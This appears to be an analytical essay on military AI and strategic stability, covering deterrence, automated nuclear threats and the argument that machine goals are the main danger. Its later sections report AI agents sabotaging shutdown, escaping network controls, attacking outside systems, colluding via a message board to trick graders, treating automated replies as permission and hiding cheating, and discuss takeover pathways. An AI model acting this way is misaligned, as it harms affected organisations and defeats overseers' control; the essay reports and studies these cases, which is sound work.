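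How exposed a slow-to-respond democracy is depends largely on the kind of response the attacker fears. If the attacker fears nuclear retaliation for an attack on the democracy's own territory, speed hardly matters. A surviving submarine can still fire a week later, and an attacker who knows this gains little from finishing in 30 hours instead of 60. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence, since countries already plan for wars that go badly. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems.

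Nuclear use generally doesn't have to wait for a vote either. The American president can order it alone, and so can the leaders of Britain and France. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, so a democracy delegated this decision in the way the fourth step predicts long before AI was a reason to do so.

Democracies differ in how they decide to use conventional force. Eisenmann describes an American executive that interprets its existing legal powers broadly and a German government under strict parliamentary control. Even German law lets the government send troops first and ask parliament afterwards if the danger is imminent. Autocracies also have delays. On the morning of the Normandy landings in 1944, German armoured reserves stood idle because only Hitler could release them, and he didn't do so until the afternoon.

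The argument is stronger when the threatened response is to retake an ally's land. Liberating a country is usually harder than defending it, and the ally's friends would have to start the next round of fighting. Still, a slow coalition managed to liberate Kuwait. Iraq overran the country in about two days in August 1990. The US Senate didn't authorise a war until January 1991, by 52 votes to 47, and the coalition expelled the Iraqis by the end of February. Deterrence had failed, but the delay didn't prevent a response. Kuwait was a monarchy, and it fell because it was small, next to a stronger army and dependent on friends who were far away. Estonia is in the same position, and I would fear for it just as much if it were a dictatorship with equally distant protectors.

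Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but an invader that has them can take land and then threaten nuclear war against anyone who tries to recover it. For a country like Estonia, this seems a more serious danger than slow parliamentary debate.

### Flournoy's case for moving faster

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks the United States should adopt military AI more quickly. She worries that China might otherwise become able to fight at a tempo the United States can't match. She thinks American progress can't be stopped, because the mathematics and the skills have spread too widely, and that trying to stop it would be a mistake. In a war over Taiwan, China would fight close to home, while American forces would arrive in smaller numbers from far away. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed aircraft and vessels could make up some of the difference. She also expects AI to help commanders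 decide faster than an adversary can respond, which might be decisive.

She warns that AI may pick the wrong targets, that an enemy could corrupt the data, and that a system built for one situation may fail in another. She wants safety standards to stay very high wherever AI plays a part in the use of force. She also discloses that she has advised Shield AI and Rhombus Power, two of the companies whose products she praises.

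Her case mixes the slowness of armed forces to buy and use new technology with the slowness of governments and allies to decide on war. Her reforms to hiring, budgets and procurement address only the first. Even if better software saves a headquarters three hours of staff work, the parliaments in the timeline still finish at hour 60. The part of her proposal that would help Estonia is the large number of cheap drones, because a government could station them there before a crisis.

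The objection is that an adversary would see the same advantage as a threat. If American commanders can act before China can respond, China has a reason to automate as well, or to act sooner in a crisis. One of Flournoy's own examples, US Strategic Command's use of AI to help alert officials when nuclear-armed missiles are moved, shows how this might happen. She says such movements often went unnoticed before. The purpose is warning, but a government whose missiles have become easier to track can't be sure the information won't be used for targeting. The last section's reasoning about striking first then applies.

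Flournoy could fairly reply that American restraint wouldn't stop China from building the same things. That is a reason to avoid falling far behind, but it doesn't show that either country is safer when both hurry. Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when enthusiasm leads people to deploy an algorithm with serious unsolved safety problems. By that standard, recent American policy looks worrying. Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, reports in *The 30-Day problem* that a Pentagon directive of January 2026 requires the latest AI models to be deployed within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for the testing Flournoy asks for. Enow calls the choice between speed and democracy a false one, partly because open scrutiny finds faults that a rushed deployment misses. Her evidence is about adopting technology, so we can infer little from it about how democracies would respond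 in a crisis.

### Whether democracies are better at threats and wars

Political scientists have long argued that democracy helps in a confrontation. In James Fearon's 1994 theory of audience costs, a leader who threatens publicly and then backs down loses support at home. Voters can remove a leader more easily than the subjects of a dictator can, so a democratic leader's public threats should be more believable. On this account, the open debate that slows a democracy down also lets the enemy see that its threats are serious.

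The nuclear case offers some support for this. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which public support made other countries' nuclear threats look more credible to British parliamentarians and to government employees in Britain and the United States. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to trap themselves, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser re-examined the record of threats and found no reliable democratic advantage. Autocracies also seem to face some audience costs.

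Any advantage democracy once gave the United States may be shrinking. In a survey experiment in several countries, Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin found that polarisation and divided government lowered foreigners' confidence in American deterrence. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, polarisation had this effect whichever party controlled the White House or Congress. Faster software won't resolve an ally's doubts about whether Washington will keep its word.

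Dan Reiter and Allan Stam counted wars since 1816 and found that democracies won more than 90 per cent of those they started, against about 60 per cent for dictatorships. They explained this largely by caution, since leaders who must face voters avoid wars they might lose. When Downes reran the analysis in 2009, counting draws and separating the states that started wars from those that joined later, the advantage was no longer statistically clear. Even if Reiter and Stam are right, choosing wars well doesn't help a democracy much when an adversary starts the war and plans to finish it within days.

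### Why an autocrat might automate first

Horowitz's 2026 article suggests that regime type may matter in a different way, because autocrats often distrust their own armed forces. They promote officers for loyalty and set up rival military organisations so that no general can carry out a coup. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who can turn their weapons on the regime. If a few loyalists can run a large robotic force from a regime-controlled command post, autocrats can rely on fewer people they don't trust.

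Autocrats fear that an officer in their nuclear forces who secretly opposes the regime will refuse an order to launch, and automation removes some of those officers. An autocrat may be reluctant at first to hand any power to a machine, but Horowitz thinks that distrust of people could eventually outweigh this reluctance, and that such regimes might accept more dangerous uses of AI. Yet the rest of the world sometimes needs an officer to refuse. A system built to prevent disobedience also removes officers like Stanislav Petrov, who served an autocracy.

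In the slow-democracy argument, democracies are under pressure to automate because they can't decide in time. Horowitz instead traces the danger to autocracies, which automate because they fear their own soldiers, leaving democracies exposed to the consequences.

The evidence for this theory is thin, as Horowitz accepts it is for the whole subject. Russia fits, with its history of semi-automatic launch and its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. But Russia also worries about its conventional weakness, and North Korea has a small arsenal as well as a dictator, so it's hard to tell whether the regime or the vulnerability is the cause. China fits less well, because it's an autocracy that has publicly committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons, which Russia has not, though a public commitment is easy to make.

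### An automated threat against NATO

An autocrat might also automate to frighten people. A threat against a nuclear-armed alliance over Estonia is hard to make convincing, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of his own country. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees him do it and can still steer. A computer that launches automatically could serve the same purpose, because it would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

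In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version he decides whether to launch, while in the other AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, Western intelligence has confirmed the order.

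Each citizen read one version, but each MP read both, in random order, because there were so few MPs. The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the other two surveys because a real system might include an override. This weakened the contrast between the versions and made an effect harder to detect.

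| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference, about 39% either way |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
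| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The difference in credibility was clearest in the first citizen survey, where chance alone would produce one so large less than one time in a thousand. Even there, 42 to 47 per cent of people still supported defying Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make the public see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and become more attached to Britain's own nuclear weapons. None of these opinions changed significantly, perhaps because a nuclear threat of any kind had already pushed them close to their limits.

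The MPs' answers matter most, because MPs are closest to real decisions. They didn't think the automated threat was more likely to be carried out, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or an unprecedented doomsday machine may have given them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations came after the result, and the experiment can't show which is right.

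The nine-point figure is also uncertain. It amounts to about ten of the 117 MPs, and the reported p-value of roughly 0.02 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 17 points. An MP who reads both versions can also guess what the researchers are comparing, although earlier research suggests this seldom distorts results much. Schwartz and Horowitz's popular summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, says automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but it doesn't mention that the MPs found them no more credible. The journal article is more careful and concludes that this null result somewhat limits the incentive to automate.

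The experiment doesn't show that democracies are easier to frighten than autocracies, because everyone in it was British. It doesn't test the speed of a response either, since nobody had a time limit. It also supplies proof that the machine is switched on, which a real autocrat would find hardest to provide. Horowitz points out elsewhere that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. Putin could announce an automatic launch system and secretly keep an off switch, and NATO might well assume that he had. To convince NATO otherwise, he would have to give up more of his own control, and with it his protection against a false alarm.

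## The case for machine goals as the main danger

People who hold the machine-goals view worry about machines that don't do what they were built to do, whereas every machine in the last two sections did, and the automatic launch system in the British survey would. They argue that developers can't reliably determine what a capable AI system will aim at, that most aims would give it a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, and that a capable enough system could therefore resist correction. Most of them developed this argument with civilian AI in mind. The claim that armed forces increase the danger came later, and fewer people have examined it closely.

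### Why a system might resist correction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He claimed that a very capable system could have almost any aim, even making as many paperclips as possible, because intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. He also claimed that the same means are useful for very different aims. Money, computing power and continued operation would help a system make paperclips, cure cancer or win a war. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Even without any fear of death or dislike of people, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off.

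An AI system can end up with the wrong goal even though its developers chose what to train it for, because developers don't write goals into a modern AI system. They have a large network of numbers attempt tasks, and they adjust the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same score in every training level, so training didn't favour either goal. The program still dodged obstacles well in the new levels, even though the intended goal hadn't carried over.

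Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest claim about the danger of machine goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having surviving children, but humans came to like sweet food and invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI trained to be helpful to acquire preferences that only partly overlap with helpfulness, and they think a superintelligence would kill everyone while satisfying those preferences. The comparison is imperfect because evolution couldn't inspect its results or plan ahead, whereas developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again. Even dog breeders, who could do only a little of this, produced animals that mostly like people.

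Bostrom's reply to this kind of optimism is the "treacherous turn". A system that understands its situation, and has a goal its developers would want to remove, serves that goal best by behaving well until they can no longer stop it. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of good goals. The theory is also hard to refute, because a system with good goals and a patient system with bad ones would pass the same tests. Misbehaviour by weaker systems, which may not yet be able to hide it, is therefore some of the most useful evidence available.

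The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more cautious argument in a report on power-seeking AI that he first circulated in 2021. He limits it to systems that outperform people at tasks that confer power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy, that can make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that making them safe may be much harder than making them look safe, and that some may seek power on a scale that people can't reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that this reasoning is conditional and doesn't imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Carlsmith allows that people may notice small failures and fix them before a large one, while Yudkowsky and Soares think people won't be able to recover from the first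 failure that matters.

### Russell's remedy and what war does to it

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine any fixed goal. He would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and treat a human order to stop as information about it. In 2016 he and his colleagues worked out why such a machine would let people switch it off.

Suppose a drone's software estimates an 80 per cent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 20 per cent chance that it is a bus. Destroying a launcher is worth 10 to the people the drone serves, and destroying a bus is worth −20. If the drone fires at once, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it first asks an officer who can recognise a bus, she stops the attack whenever it would do harm, and the average result is 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, asking replaces every negative result with zero, so the average can't be lower than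 if the drone acts at once, and the software has no incentive to disable the officer's veto.

Asking is beneficial only because the software is unsure whether the vehicle is a launcher. If it were certain, firing and asking would both yield 10, and the veto would add no value.

The calculation also assumes that asking takes no time. If a reply takes two minutes and half of all launchers have driven away by then, asking yields only 4, the same as firing at once. If replies took any longer, software with exactly the aims Russell wants would have a reason to fire without asking the officer. Such delays are common in combat, so this remedy would work poorly there even if someone learns to build it. Developers don't use this design for today's leading models.

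### What armed forces might add

Armed forces can acquire a misaligned system by buying one. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with prominent AI companies. They expect general-purpose models to become part of existing military tools, which would bring any faults in the models into those tools. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, think current safety methods can't guarantee that such models will behave reliably in military use.

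Unlike civilian users of AI, armed forces have weapons, and they also connect systems that a cautious engineer would keep apart. The Pentagon's plan for joint command would link sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to make sense of the data. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same strategy. The plan is far from complete, since in 2025 the US government's audit office was still recommending a framework to measure its progress. If it succeeds, a fault in a model that sorts conventional intelligence could more easily affect the nuclear forces than it can now.

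Military training might also encourage habits that make a system harder for its owners to control. An enemy will jam a drone's radio, send it forged orders and try to shut it down, so a good military drone has to keep working when it loses contact and must ignore orders it can't verify. Its owners may one day want to stop it too. The drone can use secret codes to tell their orders from the enemy's, but only while the codes and the radio work. A more general system that learned from thousands of simulated wars would also get practice at deceiving opponents and protecting its own access to information. Whether it would use those skills against its owners is unknown. A chess program trained to beat opponents doesn't attack its programmers, but it has no information about them, while a more general system might have information about its owners.

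Secrecy makes faults harder to find. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often with access to other software. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 per cent of cases. These were mostly civilian cases that affected outsiders, who could complain. A ministry whose system took such actions on a classified network would have less reason to publish anything, so other armed forces using the same model might not learn of the fault.

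Fujimoto and Benz illustrate a related difficulty with a Cold War case. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI system's goals, so an army has no such way to reassure a rival or check its own systems.

Rivalry adds pressure to hurry, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule for deploying new models shows that this pressure can shape policy. None of this proves that military systems are more likely than civilian ones to acquire bad goals. Misalignment researchers don't usually start with weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes autonomous weapons as misuse, because people choose to deploy them, and misalignment as a separate category, though it says the categories overlap in practice. The military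 case is mostly that misalignment would do more harm in armed forces and take longer to discover.

### The drone that did not attack its operator

The best-known example of misaligned military AI is a simulation that was never run. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator who could forbid particular strikes. He said the drone killed the operator for preventing it from hitting targets. When its trainers penalised it for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Newspapers around the world repeated the story.

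The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still thought the outcome plausible.

Suppose, as a thought experiment, that a drone earns one point for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and its operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys her scores 7, while one that kills her and destroys every site scores 10. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing her, the drone can still score 10 by destroying the tower that relays her orders, because the penalty covers only the method they anticipated. The trainers could instead require her approval for every strike. Killing her would then end the drone's chance of scoring, but deceiving her into approving the forbidden strikes would still earn it 10.

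A simple learning program would find the first trick, shooting the operator, only if its simulation allowed this and the program happened to try it. That is one reason to doubt that a real Air Force test would have gone this way. A general-purpose language model might work out the trick without trying it first, because it was trained on text about operators and radio towers.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

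There is now evidence of AI systems exceeding their instructions, though almost all of it comes from software tests and none from weapons. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in their tests once the instructions made clear that shutting down took priority over finishing. Much of what looked like self-preservation was probably a conflict between two instructions.

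A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

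The test contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone, but they set up a shared message board. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had already obtained an answer by cheating and wrongly expected the scorer to reject it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so attacking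 Hugging Face didn't raise these agents' scores.

Some agents noted the problem in their written reasoning. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then cited reaching the solution as a reason to continue. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests. People bore more of the blame in this case, because a configuration mistake had left another company's test environment connected to the open internet.

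The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had problems with agents during tests that month. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Some targeted real people and organisations, although none succeeded and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI couldn't establish how far the model understood that the people were real. OpenAI says in its account of the tests that nobody had told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, and AISI accepts this as a possible cause.

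Models from more than one company cheat on tests. AISI said in July that every model it tested sometimes took prohibited or out-of-scope actions to reach its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When testers questioned them afterwards, models often failed to admit it.

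### The GPT-6 Astra tests

In September, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. The tests ran in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking, switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out such targets.

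Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This raises doubts about relying on an approval step to control a weapon, because a busy officer who approves everything resembles that automatic reply.

The figures don't show that Astra was four or five times as willing as Sol to break the rules, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If Sol had attempted attacks just as often but failed four times in five, the figures would have been roughly the same. But AISI also found that Astra carried out several kinds of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate, so skill may not fully explain the difference. AISI's main worry is that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation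 and behaved differently as a result.

OpenAI's safety report on Astra, by contrast, describes it as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The conflicting findings could both be correct, because a model might behave better in ordinary coding work and still do more damage when a hard hacking task gives it an incentive to misbehave. The simulation results would then be a poor guide to military use, which is more like the hacking task.

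More cases have followed. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics site and read non-public files. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That month a research company called Trajectory Labs ordered agents never to give up on the impossible task of finding official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the real problems. The Russian technology site andreyex.ru relays this account at second hand in *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. It says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch couldn't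 confirm. If the account is accurate, an impossible task combined with great persistence caused trouble again about eight weeks after OpenAI had named that combination as a cause of the July attack.

### Whether the agents had goals of their own

These cases show that AI systems with access to networks will sometimes act beyond their authority, occasionally against real targets. They are much weaker evidence that such systems have lasting goals their makers never gave them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously (Fortune, 2026). METR and Redwood found that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, although many tried to hide signs of cheating from the scorer.

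The lack of malice isn't much comfort, because Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malice. The July attack fits well with his claim that agents with different goals have reason to use the same means. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

Some agents volunteered to end their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. A system that valued survival for its own sake wouldn't do this, but one that valued it only as a means might, if others would carry on its work, which is roughly what Bostrom would predict. Switching off one agent may therefore achieve little. OpenAI had accidentally wiped an earlier version of the message board while repairing its systems, and agents rebuilt it within days.

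OpenAI's account of the model's training is perhaps the best evidence for the first step of the machine-goals argument. As training continued, the model tried more often to cheat by probing the test system, and agents sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI thinks training rewarded some of this behaviour, though nobody at the company intended it to. Leaders noticed the pattern only when they looked back after the attack. This behaviour still falls well short of a long-term plan to gain power.

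### From a hacked company to mass death

Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, objects that nobody has demonstrated a path from such misbehaviour to mass death. He seems right about the evidence. The July attack exposed passwords and a limited amount of private data. None of the systems controlled a weapon, and people stopped the agents once they understood what was happening.

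Sienicki and Sienicki, who take extinction seriously, accept much of the point. In their account, a dangerous act must have real effects, those effects must spread, attempts to stop them must fail, and recovery must fail too. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. The incidents of 2026 provide good evidence of dangerous acts with some real effects, but little evidence about the later steps.

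Yudkowsky and Soares answer demands for a detailed path to catastrophe with an analogy to chess. Someone who plays against a far stronger opponent can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be confident of losing. The analogy is persuasive only for a system far more capable than humanity, which no current system is. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas a system in a data centre starts with none and must get money, machines or human help before it can do much with its skill. Armed forces matter to the argument because they might provide these resources.

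Recent tests suggest that network defences are becoming less of an obstacle to AI systems. In December 2026 AISI reported that two versions of Astra had taken over a simulated company network with strong defences in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains, AISI had assigned the models this task, so the result is not evidence of misalignment. The network also had no human defenders, and a mistake in its design gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Breaking into such a network is still very different from launching a missile, which usually requires authorised people and equipment kept off ordinary networks. Systems like these may be most likely to cause mass death if a frightened government mistakes an agent's intrusion for an enemy attack, which would also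 be a case of strategic instability.

### Whether armed forces would keep control

A common objection is that armed forces especially insist on obedience, and a general gains nothing from a drone that decides for itself whom to fight. Biden and Xi also directly addressed the fear of machines starting a nuclear war when they agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear use, as Ford (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the relationship between AI and stability may change as armed forces gain experience with the technology.

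The promises are weak. The main declarations on military AI are voluntary and carry no penalties, and a UN group on autonomous weapons has met since 2017 without producing a binding agreement (Global Challenges Foundation, 2025). But an army would want control of its own weapons even without a treaty, so the better reply is that wanting control doesn't guarantee having it.

OpenAI also wanted control of its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and the security team repaired the damage without realising what the messages meant. Testing resumed, and the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the attack with its own models only on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first sighting, even though it had many AI experts who could read the agents' reasoning.

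A careful army might reduce the danger from machine goals by keeping systems off the internet, requiring two people to authorise a launch and leaving AI out of the most dangerous jobs, as nuclear forces mostly have so far. These precautions are probably the strongest reason to doubt that machine goals are the main danger of military AI. But a government would be tempted to relax them if it thought a rival was getting ahead.

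### Whether a takeover would need an army

Another objection, from inside the machine-goals view, is that a system clever enough to defeat humanity could presumably invent its own weapons or pay people to build them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story, an escaped AI does its worst damage with an engineered disease. If they are right about such systems, it makes little difference whether an army or a chatbot company builds the first one, and keeping AI away from missiles would not save anyone.

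This is a good objection to treating weapons as the central problem, but it applies only to the most capable systems. A superintelligence might be able to take over without weapons. There may also be less capable systems that could succeed only if someone had already connected them to weapons, while weak systems would fail even with missiles. Nobody knows how long AI will stay in the middle range, or whether that will give people enough time to respond.

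A catastrophe also doesn't require a takeover. Maas and colleagues count a million deaths across several regions as a catastrophe. A misaligned system with authority over part of a nuclear force could cause that many deaths in an afternoon, even if it couldn't run the world afterwards or keep itself switched on. Access to an army's weapons might determine whether such a system could cause a catastrophe at all.

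## The case that military AI changes less than either side claims

The instability view and the machine-goals view both assume that armed forces will give AI important work and that this will change how wars start or spread. Sceptics doubt one assumption or the other. Some expect commanders to keep AI out of the most dangerous jobs or think it will work badly in war, while others think new technology seldom causes escalation by itself. Few claim military AI is harmless. Sceptics also write much more about deterrence than about machine goals. Horowitz confines *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* to software built for particular tasks, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, dismisses superhuman general AI as science fiction.

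### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks the danger depends heavily on the gap between how good a technology is and how good its users think it is. He expects trust to pass through three stages.

In the first, people trust the technology more than it deserves and stop looking for its mistakes, like a driver who follows a phone's directions off a bridge. Such overconfidence could do great harm when software trained on too few examples has to recognise a missile launch. Horowitz thinks AI is most likely to damage strategic stability at this stage, because armed forces might rely on it for early warning, or overrate what it lets them see and take chances in a crisis.

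Accidents and disappointments then lower people's trust while the technology keeps improving, so people come to trust it too little. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well, and this probably hurt their army. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to ignore software that could expose a false alarm. In the last stage, calibration, experience brings people's expectations into line with what the technology can do. Horowitz allows that a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, because a suspicious officer checks whether the warning is real.

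Calibration requires feedback, however, and nuclear warning provides very little. An officer who watches for missiles can learn how often the software raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real attack. Developers also lack data on real attacks, so Horowitz expects them to train such software on simulated ones. The Pentagon also requires that units get new models within 30 days of release, so a system could be replaced before its users have learned its faults. Nuclear warning might therefore take a very long time to reach the third stage, if it ever does.

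### Why commanders would want to keep control

The other half of Horowitz's framework concerns motives. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether a war escalates, so they have good reason not to give up that choice in advance. Armed forces also want weapons that work, so they have reason to be wary of software that an enemy can hack or that fails on unfamiliar data. The American military has already adopted AI more slowly because it is hard to prove that AI is reliable. In 2016, while the Air Force was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

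How far these motives prevail depends on a state's confidence in its second-strike capability. A government that is sure its submarines will survive gains little from a faster but less reliable launch system, while one that expects to lose everything in the first hour might accept the unreliability. On this account, the most dangerous state is an insecure one that also overrates AI. A secure state that overrates AI might still misuse it in a conventional war, but would have less reason to give it control of nuclear systems.

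Horowitz admits that almost no evidence exists to test this. Armed forces have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, and he thinks it is hard to make a strong empirical claim about the effects, "or even a weak one." His conclusion is a prediction based on what states should want, so it depends on whether his account of their motives is right.

### Why war suits AI badly

Lindsay doubts that AI will work well enough in war to have the effects people fear. He describes today's AI as inexpensive prediction, which fills in missing information from past data. A weather program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much someone minds getting wet. AI therefore needs good data and people who have settled what they want. Businesses can often supply both, but militaries seldom can, because wars are rare and full of deception, and governments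 and armies argue about their aims throughout.

He goes through eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out for successful machine learning. War doesn't meet most of them. It seems to meet the condition that users can tolerate errors, since bombs often miss, but not in nuclear operations. Another condition is that the task doesn't change quickly, so if AI sped up war, as the instability view predicts, it would undermine a condition it needs to work.

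Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. Military software usually became reliable only after programmers repaired it in the field. With missile defence, the whole war would last 30 to 90 minutes, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand.

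Lindsay expects AI to do best in the most bureaucratic parts of war, such as logistics and intelligence analysis. The use of AI to select targets in Iran partly fits this, since targeting staffs follow set procedures. His claim that machines predict while people judge looks weaker than it did in 2023. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 chose many of their own intermediate steps, although people gave them the original task.

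A bigger difficulty is that armies can deploy software that works badly. Lindsay gives good reasons to expect AI to fail in unfamiliar situations, but the instability view is largely about such failures. His argument is reassuring only if armed forces discover the weakness before they depend on the system. He also doesn't expect robots to make war gentler, because an enemy facing them can't tell how much suffering their owners would accept and may attack civilians or prolong the war to find out.

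### AI for the side that hides

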